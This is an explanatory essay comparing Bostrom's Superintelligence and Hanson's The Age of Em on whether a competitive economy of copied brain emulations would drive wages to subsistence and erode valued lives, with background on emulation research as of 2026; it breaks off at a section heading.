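# Would a competitive economy of brain emulations be a good future? The dispute between Bostrom's Superintelligence and Hanson's The Age of Em

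## What is a brain emulation, and why would copying one drive wages down?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to run a human mind on a computer, using a model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built such a model of a human or mouse brain. The idea interests economists as well as neuroscientists because software is cheap to copy. Anyone who could run one skilled worker as a program could run a million copies of her, all competing for the same jobs.

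Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered such a future in *Superintelligence* (2014). Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote a whole book about it, *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em" is his word for a person who exists as a running brain emulation. Both expect competition to push the pay of copied workers down towards the cost of running them. Bostrom fears that such a world could lose what makes life valuable, while Hanson thinks most of the people in it would have lives worth living.

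### Scan, model, run

Bostrom co-wrote the usual technical reference, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008). It drew on a 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson also attended, so Bostrom and Hanson's later dispute is not really about the technology.

Emulating a brain takes three steps. First, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them finely enough to follow the narrowest nerve fibres. The workshop's participants put the necessary resolution at about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Today's scanning methods destroy the brain. Next, software turns the images into a model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), sorting the cells into types and estimating the numbers that determine how each cell responds. Finally, a computer runs the model, calculating from moment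 to moment how every part changes in response to the parts connected to it. Either a simulated body or cameras and robot limbs provide sensory input and carry out movements.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a brain could be emulated without knowing how it produces a thought. They think a full inventory of its parts, plus the local rules by which each part changes, would be enough, and the larger behaviour would emerge from these as it does in a real brain. This assumes what they call scale separation, which means that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which the finer details don't affect what happens above. Computers have such a level, because the logic of a chip does not depend on the path of each electron, so a programmer can emulate an old computer without simulating its electrons. Whether brains have one is an open question, and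 Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if they don't. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level lay somewhere between a network of firing neurons and the chemistry inside small compartments of each cell.

A brain emulation must do more than imitate a person. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The difference would matter to an employer too, since a law firm that copied its best litigator would be paying for her judgement in cases she had never seen.

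How much of a person the copy must preserve depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom rank several criteria for success, and the economic argument needs only the one they call social role-fit, which an emulation meets if it can do all the tasks of some normally human job. They think this requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. Whether the emulation is conscious, and whether it is the same person as the original, are separate criteria that they leave aside. The wage argument would therefore hold even if ems felt nothing.

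### What changes when a worker is software

Every human lawyer needs years of training, but an em could be trained once and then copied with its skills intact. In remarks that Gizmodo reported, Hanson imagines training one em as a good lawyer and then making "a billion copies who are all good lawyers". If the training cost, hypothetically, $500,000, it would come to fifty cents per copy for a million copies.

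An em also has no fixed speed. With ten times the hardware, it thinks and works roughly ten times as fast, as long as the computation can still be divided among the extra processors. A year of its working life then takes about five weeks and costs about the same as before. A slower em costs less per calendar year, which would suit a job that is mostly waiting.

Finally, an em can live and do office work in a virtual world. It needs no food, flat or commute, and it needs a robot body only for physical work. Computer hardware, energy and cooling make up nearly all of its subsistence wage, the pay that just covers the cost of staying alive. That wage falls whenever computing gets cheaper, whereas a human's subsistence wage can't fall below the cost of meeting the body's needs.

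### How copying sets the wage

In an invented example, a human earns 50,000 dollars a year, and an em who does the same job equally well costs 100 dollars a year to run. A further assumption, which keeps the arithmetic simple, is that employers spend 50 billion dollars a year on this kind of work whatever the wage, so there are a million such jobs at the start.

The first em takes a job at close to the full salary, and someone (the em, its owner, or whoever lent it the hardware) makes 49,900 dollars a year above cost. That profit is the reason to make another copy. The second copy earns nearly as much, and so does the thousandth. But employers will hire millions of extra workers for less valuable jobs only if the labour is cheap, so the wage falls. At 5,000 dollars a year, a copy still earns 4,900 above cost, so the copying continues. It stops when the wage falls to 100 dollars, the yearly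 cost of running a copy, because another copy would then make no profit.

| Running cost per em | Wage | Workers hired | Surplus from one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50,000 | 1 million | $49,900 |
| $100 | $5,000 | 10 million | $4,900 |
| $100 | $500 | 100 million | $400 |
| $100 | $100 | 500 million | $0 |
| $50 (after halving) | $100 | 500 million | $50 |
| $50 | $50 | 1 billion | $0 |

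The last two rows show what happens when better chips halve the running cost. Each of the 500 million ems briefly earns twice what it needs. That gap makes copying profitable again, so copying continues until there are a billion ems earning 50 dollars each. The whole gain goes into a larger population, and each em can buy only as much running time as before.

The assumption about employers' spending affects only how many ems there are. If employers had less use for extra workers, copying would stop at a smaller population, but the wage would still be 100 dollars. Skill would also earn no premium, because a brilliant litigator and a mediocre clerk need about the same amount of hardware, and neither is scarce once copying is free.

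The argument also depends on competition. If only one person could do the job, her copies could agree to stay few and keep their wages high. A single serious rival makes that hard, since each side gains by undercutting the other. The argument also requires some able people who would accept such terms, though very few among billions would be enough. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that cheap copying would make Darwinian selection a powerful force on human values again. Most uploads, his earlier term for ems, would then value life even when it was hard or short, since people who felt that way would leave more copies.

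If hardware were scarce, a billion new ems might bid up the price of chips and electricity. Wages would then rise with running costs, but the extra money would go to whoever owned the chip factories and power stations.

A human in the same job would have to accept a wage of 100 dollars, which no human can live on. In 1994 Hanson expected total wealth to rise even so, and humans who owned land, shares or hardware could share in the gains. Human wages also need not fall at once. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which models intelligent machines in general, found two opposing effects. While the machines are expensive, they do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and the humans who work alongside them become more productive and earn more. Once the machines are cheap enough to do most jobs, the replacement of humans can outweigh this gain, and wages can then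 fall as fast as computer prices. An em that cost a million dollars a year would take a handful of jobs and might raise everyone else's pay, while one that cost 100 dollars would take nearly all jobs.

### Malthus, and why copying would revive him

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that when workers earn more than they need to live, more of their children survive, more workers share the same land, and wages fall back. Economists call an economy Malthusian when its population grows until income per head falls to near subsistence.

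The Malthusian model describes farming societies before about 1800 fairly well. It failed after industrialisation, partly because output started to grow faster than population. If every couple raises four children, a population doubles each generation, which is growth of two or three per cent a year, and few industrial populations kept that up for long. Families also chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, the reverse of what Malthus predicted, so the extra income stayed with the people already alive. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, calls the model a colossal failure for biological humans but grants that it works well once human minds can be copied like software. He quotes the wage argument from *The Age of Em*, that ems in competitive supply should lower wages to near the full cost of the hardware that runs them.

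Because ems can be copied, neither fast economic growth nor low birth rates would protect their wages. A new em needs a computer and a file transfer, so the population can grow as quickly as factories turn out hardware. Hanson expects the em economy to grow at an unprecedented pace, perhaps doubling every month or even every few weeks, but the population could keep up because the factories that expand the economy also make the computers that ems run on. Falling birth rates held human numbers down because most people preferred small families and the exceptions took decades to add up. If one em in a thousand wanted to copy herself, her copies could fill every vacancy as soon as the hardware was available. Wages would then be near subsistence, if not exactly at it.

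### Who could stop the copying

A multipolar scenario is a future in which many powers compete and none controls the world. The powers could be states, companies or, in an em economy, large groups of copies. Restraint is hard to sustain under such competition because a firm that paid its ems 1,000 dollars a year when they cost 100 to run would lose its customers to a firm that paid less, and a country that capped copying would lose the work to computers elsewhere.

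Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be good or bad, but it could prevent unwanted competition, for instance by limiting the number of copies or guaranteeing each em an income. The wage argument so far therefore assumes either a multipolar world or a singleton that chooses to leave the labour market alone.

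### How far emulation has come by 2026

Scanning has moved fastest. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the full wiring of about ten specimens, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It covers over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. The largest mouse volume that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The largest human volume they list is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked and corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

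Costs are dropping, though. A 2023 estimate put the cost of a full mouse brain map at $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay, says that new ways of swelling and colour-coding tissue, together with automated proofreading, could make the same map possible in about five years for $100 million.

The modelling step is further behind. A wiring map gives the connections between neurons but leaves out most of what determines how each neuron responds. Researchers can fill some of this gap by recording living brains, but the best recordings reach about half the neurons of the worm, around 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish, and about a million cells in the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect full single-neuron recording of mammalian brains to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.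 Researchers will therefore have to learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which nobody has yet done. This seems a more serious obstacle than the price of microscopes, because money alone may not remove it.

A demonstration can easily suggest more scientific progress than has been made. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats, and many viewers took it for an uploaded insect. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company explained that it had joined existing models of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. The main brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons. It steers the body through a small set of output neurons, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly some of these would act. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies,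 produce the walking movements. Learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing. The Carboncopies Foundation, which campaigns for rigorous standards in brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body was so thoroughly pre-programmed that even random signals could be made to look like a fly's behaviour. It also asked whether the model carried the memories of any individual fly. That question matters most for the wage argument, because a law firm would have little use for a generic human brain without any person's training.

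Eon aims to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in*. That looks very optimistic given the state of mouse brain mapping, unless the company is using "emulation" loosely. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes one of the largest and most realistic mouse brain models to date, which covers only the cortex. It has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses and runs on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Its builders worked from general databases of cell types and connections, so it represents a generic mouse cortex rather than a copy of a particular mouse's.

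Researchers can already run a crude model of the brain at human scale. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, according to Asimov Press. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses a real one has. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time.

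At that speed, 14,000 processors would take 120 years to do a year of work, or 1.68 million processor-years. If a processor rents for a dollar an hour (an assumed price), the bill is about 15 billion dollars. Running costs would have to halve about eighteen times before this em could undercut the worker on 50,000 dollars in the invented wage example, and about twenty-seven times to reach 100 dollars. The estimate is rough, since better programming would lower the bill and a realistic brain would raise it. But it shows that the wage argument depends on a very large fall in running costs.

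The Asimov Press essay forecasts that the first human brain will likely run on a computer within the next few decades, and *The Age of Em* allows perhaps a century for ems to become cheap. Neither Hanson's argument nor Bostrom's depends on a date. Both books consider what would follow if emulation worked, so a reader can accept their economics while doubting that anyone will ever scan a brain well enough. Hanson's forecast also assumes, as his 1994 paper did, that emulation arrives before people learn to build other kinds of machines as capable as humans.

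## What did Bostrom's Superintelligence expect of such an economy?

Bostrom discusses the em economy in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, "Multipolar scenarios". Most of the book is about the danger that a single superintelligent machine could take control of the world and pursue goals its makers never wanted. A world of many competing machines or emulations might look safer, because the rivals could keep one another in check. Bostrom wrote the chapter partly to test this, so he asks what life would be like in such a world.

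Bostrom starts from a simple case, which he credits to Hanson, with little regulation, strong property rights and cheap digital minds that arrive fairly quickly. In an endnote he says he chose it because it is the easiest case for standard economics to analyse, and that it may not be the most likely or desirable. His conclusions are therefore conditional on that case. "Digital minds" covers both ems and programs that engineers design from scratch, but the passages on workers' lives mostly concern ems.

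### Rich humans, at first

Bostrom says plainly that cheap copying would push wages down. He allows an exception for work that customers want a human to do, as some people now pay extra for handmade goods, but he doesn't know how common such preferences would be. He compares human workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more productive before cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. The number later recovered to just under 10 million because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure. Human workers might find a similar niche serving very rich customers, but those without one could starve if they had no other income.

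Unlike horses, many humans own capital. Bostrom estimates that about 30 per cent of world income has long gone to the owners of capital and 70 per cent to workers. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners, and total income would be far larger than it is now. Even a small pension fund could then grow into a fortune, and people who owned nothing could live on tax-funded support or charity.

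Bostrom roughly estimates the cost of the pension in an endnote. Paying seven billion people 90,000 dollars a year each would take 630 trillion dollars, about ten times world output when he wrote. But output grew about nineteenfold in the twentieth century, and two more centuries at that rate would multiply it by about 360. The pension would then cost about 3 per cent of output. Bostrom thinks machine intelligence might bring that much growth far sooner.

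### Population growth up to the limit of resources

These sums assume that the population stays constant, and Bostrom doesn't think it would. He says a population of ems could double in minutes and would soon use up all the available hardware. He expects that biological humans would also eventually multiply until they used up the available resources, if technology stopped improving, because people who want many children would gradually make up more of the population. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, whose women have nine children on average.

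Settling other planets would only delay the problem. Bostrom estimates in the same paper that the resources within reach of a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would grow roughly with the square of time. Between year 10 and year 20, those resources would increase fourfold, while a population that doubled every year would increase about a thousandfold.

Private property offers some protection, which Bostrom explains with a model of clans that follow different policies. In an example with invented numbers, two copy clans (all the ems copied from one original human form a copy clan) each have an income of a million dollars a year, and an em costs 100 dollars a year to run. One clan stops at 1,000 members, who have 1,000 dollars each. The other keeps copying until it has 10,000 members with 100 dollars each. As long as each clan supports only its own members, the first stays rich.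 If a government pooled the two incomes and shared them equally, everyone would get about 182 dollars. Because that is above the running cost, the second clan could afford to start copying again, and it would stop when there were 20,000 ems in all, each with 100 dollars.

Redistribution without a limit on copying would therefore make everyone equally poor. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom gave the same warning about a guaranteed income for uploads, as he then called ems. If they could reproduce freely, the programme would go bankrupt very quickly, however fast the economy grew.

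Property would protect humans less reliably than it seems to, because the clans that save the most would come to own most of the economy. Bostrom describes their members as misers who "own half the city and live under a bridge". Humans might also earn less on their savings than machines that could both own a business and run it very well. The human share of the economy would then shrink towards zero, although human wealth could still grow in absolute terms.

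All of this depends on the law continuing to protect property. Bostrom credits the researcher Carl Shulman with pointing out that a digital society might run a thousand times faster than ours. A human with fifty years left would then need that society to keep respecting her property through 50,000 years of its own history.

### Life in an "algorithmic economy"

The section "Life in an algorithmic economy" covers both the remaining humans and the machines that do the work. Bostrom thinks that if the human population also grew to its limit, most people might be idle and very poor, living off tiny savings or state pensions.

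Bostrom explains in an endnote why such poor people wouldn't work. Suppose survival costs a dollar a day, the going wage is one cent an hour, and each hour of work makes a person need two cents' more food. Work then loses money, so people stay idle. He also raises the possibility that humans would take drugs to stunt their growth and slow their metabolism, and perhaps end up as barely conscious brains in vats. *Superintelligence 18*, written by the organiser of an online reading group on the book, doubts that these outcomes are especially likely. It argues that humans would do quite well if they owned some capital, kept most of it and did not multiply too fast, and it does not consider the risks on those points large.

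If the workers in such an economy are conscious, Bostrom says, their welfare could be the most important feature of the outcome, because they might far outnumber us. He thinks it might hardly matter whether they are slaves or free employees. A free worker on a subsistence wage spends all of it on staying alive, and an owner would pay the same costs for a slave, so neither worker has anything left over.

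A law that raised wages might not change this. Investors would profit most from copying workers who were content with subsistence pay. With enough selection, and perhaps some changes to the workers' code, they could even produce workers who chose to hand any surplus back to their owners, whom Bostrom calls "voluntary slaves". To the objection that nobody could design such a person, he replies that with ems an employer could get quite far just by choosing among existing human characters. He also assumes that by then people would have more or less perfected the methods for shaping a digital mind's motives. Without that large assumption, workers who return their surplus pay are much less plausible.

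A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* called selecting for such donors fanciful and unnecessary. Workers near subsistence have little to give away, so an investor only needs people willing to make copies of themselves that will earn low wages. This seems right for an economy with no wage law. Bostrom's donors would matter only where a law kept pay above subsistence, and they would make that law useless.

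Bostrom is much less definite about how these lives would feel. He suggests that employers would end many ems after a day's work, but leaves open whether the ems would enjoy the day.

### Evolution is "not necessarily up"

Bostrom rejects the optimistic argument that, since evolution began with simple replicators and produced minds, language and reason, competition in an economy of copies may also produce something good. Evolution has also produced an enormous amount of suffering. Its progress may have been luck, and our own history can't settle the matter. Even if life died out on 99.9999 per cent of planets before anyone evolved who could think about it, observers on the few remaining planets would still look back on a steady rise from microbes to minds, just as we do. And even if the rise was inevitable, it might not continue. Organisms might go on becoming more complex while losing the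 qualities we care about.

Bostrom lists many of those qualities, including music, humour, romance, play, friendship, parenting and sport, and says there is "no guarantee that any of these would remain adaptive". He suggests that the most successful workers might do nothing but dull, intense work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Such a world, he says, might seem "abhorrent, worthless, or merely impoverished", depending on one's theory of value.

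Bostrom argues that evolution is no guide to what is good. He presents drudgery only as a possible outcome of such an economy and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### The two dystopias of 2004

Much of this comes from *The Future of Human Evolution*, which Bostrom published ten years before the book and had circulated in draft since 2001. Some passages of the chapter repeat it almost word for word. He wrote the paper against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's record gives us good reason to expect it to keep producing desirable results. In both of the paper's dystopias, the world keeps growing richer and more complex.

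In the scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", ems hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their decision-making, until perhaps nothing conscious remains. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but have given up nearly everything that makes life worth having. The second scenario is closer to Hanson's em economy, because the ems he describes are still people.

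Bostrom then distinguishes two kinds of agent. Eudaemonic agents (from the Greek word for flourishing) are conscious and spend some of their time and money on things they value for their own sake. Fitness-maximisers do whatever leaves the most copies of themselves or gathers the most resources. An em who plays the violin in the evenings because she loves it is eudaemonic, but if she sold the violin to pay for another copy of herself, she would be behaving like a fitness-maximiser.

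Eudaemonic agents could lose to fitness-maximisers in two ways. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrank. To illustrate the second, suppose each group starts with half of all wealth and earns 3 per cent a year. The fitness-maximisers reinvest everything, while the eudaemonic agents spend a third of their earnings on music and friends, so their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. After 500 years the eudaemonic agents would be about 20,000 times richer than when they started, but they would own less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth.

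Bostrom would still call that outcome a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would be using up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported far more worthwhile lives. Someone who compared the future with the present could call it a great success. How worrying the argument is depends on which standard we use, and we can't settle that with economics.

### Why play and art might stop paying

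Bostrom argues that music and jokes could be a waste of effort in such an economy even though evolution produced them, because they used to be useful in ways that may not last. Young animals play mainly to learn skills they will need as adults, but an em copied from a trained adult already has its skills. Many other activities may have evolved as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an enormous tail, so peahens evolved to find large tails attractive. Human art or wit may similarly have advertised health, intelligence or status.

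Bostrom doubts that display would survive in a digital economy, though he admits he can't rule it out, since agents would still need to show one another what they were like. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which agents that reproduce by copying wouldn't need. Future agents might also have less wasteful ways to prove themselves. Just as a bank deciding on a loan looks at account statements and ignores the customer's Rolex, an em could let an auditor test it or inspect its code. An employer hiring the thousandth copy of an accountant would already know how the first 999 had worked out.

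Even if display survived, it might not be worth having. Bostrom mentions the Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest, who competed for status by destroying vast amounts of their own wealth in public.

In another of the reading group's discussions, *Superintelligence 17*, a commenter pointed out that auditing already exists, yet men don't woo women with an app from an accounting firm that vouches for their wealth, fitness and social skills. One reply was that the first man to try it would look weird, and another was that a bank statement shows money but not culture. The second reply is a real problem for Bostrom, because the best way to find out whether someone is funny is to talk to them. But it protects humour only among agents who still choose their friends for it, and an employer who wants accurate accounts has no reason to select for it.

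### What competition would have to be like

Besides competition, one condition for Bostrom's conclusion is that pleasures cost more than they return. The invented em from the wage argument costs 100 dollars a year to run. If she spends a tenth of her time on music, each full year of work from her costs about 111 dollars. A rival who never stops costs 100, so the employer copies the rival. But if the music makes her more than a ninth more productive per hour, her work is cheaper than the rival's, and competition would favour music lovers. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of these is true, only that nobody has given a good reason to be confident about the happier answer.

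There must also be workers who lack the taste for music and are as good at the job. In 2004 Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some people alive now would give up leisure and make many copies of themselves. Some surely would, but it is less clear that they include the best litigators and engineers. If they don't, employers would have to remove the taste from a skilled worker without damaging the skill.

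The losers must also lose their resources. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says "hobbyist" ems would eventually lose out if resources flow from less efficient to more efficient participants. An em who lives on wages has no choice, since nobody will pay her the extra 11 dollars. One who owns her hardware or has savings can pay it herself as long as the law protects her property. Competition among wage earners would put pressure on nearly all ems if few of them owned anything, and on far fewer if they owned a good deal.

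A patient music lover could also try to imitate the fitness-maximisers by working and saving now in order to play later. Bostrom raised two problems with this strategy in his 2004 paper. Her values would have to survive a very long wait, during which she might change or leave descendants who did not share them. And if everyone like her scaled back in advance to stay competitive, the good things would vanish early, even though many people still wanted them. So she might keep her wealth while nobody heard the violin for a long time.

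The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the question in a public talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). He tried to separate the problems that better arrangements could fix from the hardest version, in which good values are at a built-in disadvantage to other values. One reader of the talk thought the danger depended largely on whether defence beats attack in space, and put the chance that it mostly does at perhaps 80 per cent. The reader guessed that ignoring "locusts", agents who care only about consuming and spreading, would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. These numbers are off the cuff, but they show how much depends on Bostrom's assumption that the more efficient side could take what others already own, or get to everything else first.

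### The case for a singleton

If the bad outcome were the default, Bostrom argued in 2004, humanity would have to take control of its own evolution. He considered two ways. The first was to stop fitness-maximisers from ever arising, which he dismissed as a complete solution. Uploads could check every copy for errors, but people also change as they grow, learn and enhance themselves, and preventing all of that would mean freezing society. Some people alive today probably have the unwanted preferences already, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them.

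Bostrom prefers to change the incentives. For instance, a government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and use the money to support ems who kept their minds whole. Fitness-maximisers could still exist and do useful work, as long as eudaemonic agents kept enough resources to thrive.

Bostrom thinks this needs a government because private spending by people who value music would fall short. Property rights might fail against powerful fitness-maximisers, and even perfect enforcement would not cover the parts of space that nobody owns yet. Eudaemonic people might change their values or raise successors with different ones. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people could all want music to exist in the far future, but none would pay because each would know that her own contribution made almost no difference.

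Bostrom thinks an ordinary state could not solve this alone, just as one country could not cap copying alone, because its rivals would outgrow it until it gave up the policy or became marginal. Only a singleton could sustain such a policy permanently. The forms he lists include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a shared moral code that enforced itself, so a singleton would not have to be a dictatorship.

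The argument is strongest where rivals can take a country's resources. A state with secure borders could keep its policy and shrink only as a share of the world, as the eudaemonic agents did while growing 20,000 times richer. Bostrom treats whether that is bad enough to justify a single power over everyone, or singleton, as a separate question. He warns that creating a singleton could increase other risks, including a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. He also says he doesn't know that the dystopian path is the default.

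### How pessimistic is the chapter?

Bostrom repeats little of this case in *Superintelligence*. In discussing the workers' welfare, he asks only that somebody or something be able to intervene if things went badly, and that people have a way to die if life became worse than death. He adds that a singleton could still emerge later, through a second technological leap or a treaty.

Bostrom concludes only that a world of many powers, even a stable one, "would not guarantee an attractive outcome". He says the life of workers could be far worse than the old Malthusian poverty, but also that the era of the emulation economy could be "quite paradisiacal" if eager, joyful workers turned out to be the most productive. He is confident that wages would fall and that nobody would choose the result because it was good, but he doesn't say which result is more likely. The chapter reads darker than that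 because he describes the bad cases in more detail and with more memorable images than the good ones, so readers may come away thinking he predicted misery.

He also expects the age of ems to be short. Millions or even trillions of copies of the best researchers, some running much faster than any human brain, would be working on better kinds of machine intelligence. He sees this as good reason to think that greatly superior artificial intelligence would soon replace human-like ems. The worst outcomes in the chapter, in which pleasure or consciousness disappears, mostly come after that.

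## What did Hanson's The Age of Em expect of it?

Bostrom treats the em economy as a short stage on the way to far greater machine intelligence. Hanson also expects it to be short, perhaps a year or two by the calendar, but a fast em would live through a thousand years or more in that time. *The Age of Em* forecasts where ems would live during those years, whom they would know, how they would work and what would happen to them in old age. Hanson spends little of the book on whether the result would be good. "I'm not advocating for this world; I'm just trying to describe a likely scenario", he told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*.

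### The idea in 1994

Hanson had worked out the core of the economics 22 years earlier in *If Uploads Come First*. The paper imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who has become an upload. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, so she considers only whether the copy's life would be worth living. She decides that it would if contract work paid enough for some minimum standard of life. If wages were well above that minimum, she might let the copy start out in debt for the price of its own brain and body. By the time copying had pushed the wage down to her minimum, lawyers who refused such terms would have lost their jobs to her copies, who would make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

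Hanson thought two things could stop wages from falling. Capable uploads might all decide that another copy wasn't worth making at the going wage. Otherwise, wages would fall until any further cut in a worker's living standard would reduce her output so much that she couldn't afford even the lower standard. He thought people's current values would stop the fall early, since few productive people would work for bare subsistence. But he expected selection to remove that limit, and lenders to speed this up by seeking out the rare people who were both capable and content with little.

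This wouldn't make ems as poor as possible. Uploads who copied themselves recklessly, just because they liked having copies, would lose out in the long run. Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gave a line of copies the best long-term return, which could include spending on leisure, and to eliminate the "frills" that didn't pay for themselves. He accepted this rule in 1994, ten years before it alarmed Bostrom.

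Hanson also expected attitudes to death to change. If an em's copy ran out of money and lost its hardware, the em would lose only the copy's experiences since the copying. He thought selection would favour people who found that not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Most of the working life he describes in the book depends on that attitude.

### One assumption and a lot of textbooks

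In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls his method simple. He assumes that ems exist and are cheap, then asks what standard results from physics, engineering, economics and sociology imply about their world. He tries not to be "creative or contrarian" about those results. When he has to choose a number, he takes the most likely one or one that keeps the analysis simple, and he usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. He wants a baseline that others can vary, and he expects the real future to be stranger.

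Hanson predicts that most ems would crowd into a few dense cities so that they could talk without noticeable delays. People in conversation barely notice a delay shorter than their reaction time, which is roughly a tenth of a second. An em running a thousand times faster than a human reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, so Hanson says such ems need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. He also expects pipes for cooling and transport to fill about half of each city's volume, because densely packed computers produce a great deal of heat.

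Each step looks reasonable, but if ten such steps were each 90 per cent likely, all ten would hold only about a third of the time. Hanson allows for this, putting the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand, according to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

Hanson makes a weaker claim for the book as a whole. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent overall. Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on Hanson's own blog, quotes the same passage with 5 per cent in place of 10, perhaps because a revised paperback came out in 2018. If the book were useless wherever its assumptions failed, and "at least" meant "about", he was giving the assumptions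 a one in three chance of holding on the earlier figure and one in six on the later one.

Besides working brain scans, Hanson assumes that brains would stay so poorly understood that nobody could usefully redesign an em beyond a limited set of mind tweaks, small deliberate changes comparable to the effect of a psychiatric drug. He also assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. That assumption looks much less safe now than it did in 2016.

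Hanson nevertheless became more confident. In the same blog post he raised the unconditional figure to 80 per cent and offered to bet at even odds. He argued that ems would run on the same hardware as other software and would keep many jobs. He also argued that the book would still be a fair guide if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income soon after they appeared. Some of the increase may come from counting more futures as close enough to the one in the book. His proposed bet left the deadline and the share of income blank, so nobody could settle it as it stands.

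### Fast minds in a fast economy

Hanson estimates how fast the em economy would grow in two ways. One starts from the time today's factories take to make machines equal to those they contain, which he puts at one to three months. Once factories also made the workers, the whole economy could double about that fast.

Hanson also extrapolates from history. The forager population doubled roughly every 250,000 years and the farming population every 1,000, while industrial output has doubled about every 15. By his count, growth became 64 to 256 times faster with each change of era. Another such jump would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months, a range that includes the monthly doubling he forecasts. Hanson admits that two past jumps are thin evidence, and reviewers have attacked his forecast growth rate.

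A typical em would find this growth slow. At a thousand times human speed, a calendar month would feel like 83 years to her, and Hanson expects her career to last about a century in her own time. The economy would double about once while she was working, compared with three times in a 45-year human career today, so she would rarely need to retrain. This is one reason Hanson settles on a thousand. Ems who ran much slower would see their jobs change before their careers ended, and ems who ran much faster couldn't meet people across the city without a noticeable lag. He expects managers and programmers to run faster than everyone else, and speed to become a mark of status.

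The few ems who needed robot bodies would want small ones, because a small body can move fast enough to keep up with a fast mind. At the typical em speed, a natural body would be two millimetres tall.

### A thousand people, copied by the billion

Hanson expects many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, nearly all of them copies of very few people. He told Klein that most would come from "the best few hundred humans", but in the book he says a thousand. If a trillion ems were copied from a thousand people, each person would have about a billion copies on average.

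There would be few clans because a copy of the best candidate for a job costs no more to run than a copy of anyone else. Hanson compares the winners to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state, and describes them as workaholics who love their jobs. Whether competition would select people who love their work is a large, separate question.

People would know each clan by a single name, such as "John", and an employer who had hired thousands of Johns would know what to expect from the next one. Hanson thinks members would trust their clan more than we trust our families. A clan would be legally liable for what its members did, so it would police them to protect its reputation. It could also advise a member on a career or a marriage from the experience of millions of near-identical people who had already made the same choice. Hanson had suggested one source of this discipline in 1994,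 noting that lenders could refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted.

Ems would spend most of their time with colleagues from other clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes employers copying successful teams whole, as many times as needed. Team members would start together, socialise mainly with one another and retire together. An em would remember having agreed to the job before the copying, which Hanson thinks would make her more grateful to exist than we are. Her employer would want steady output, though, so if she became depressed or lovesick, the team might replace her with a version of herself from before the trouble started.

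### Nearly everyone at work, and everyone rested

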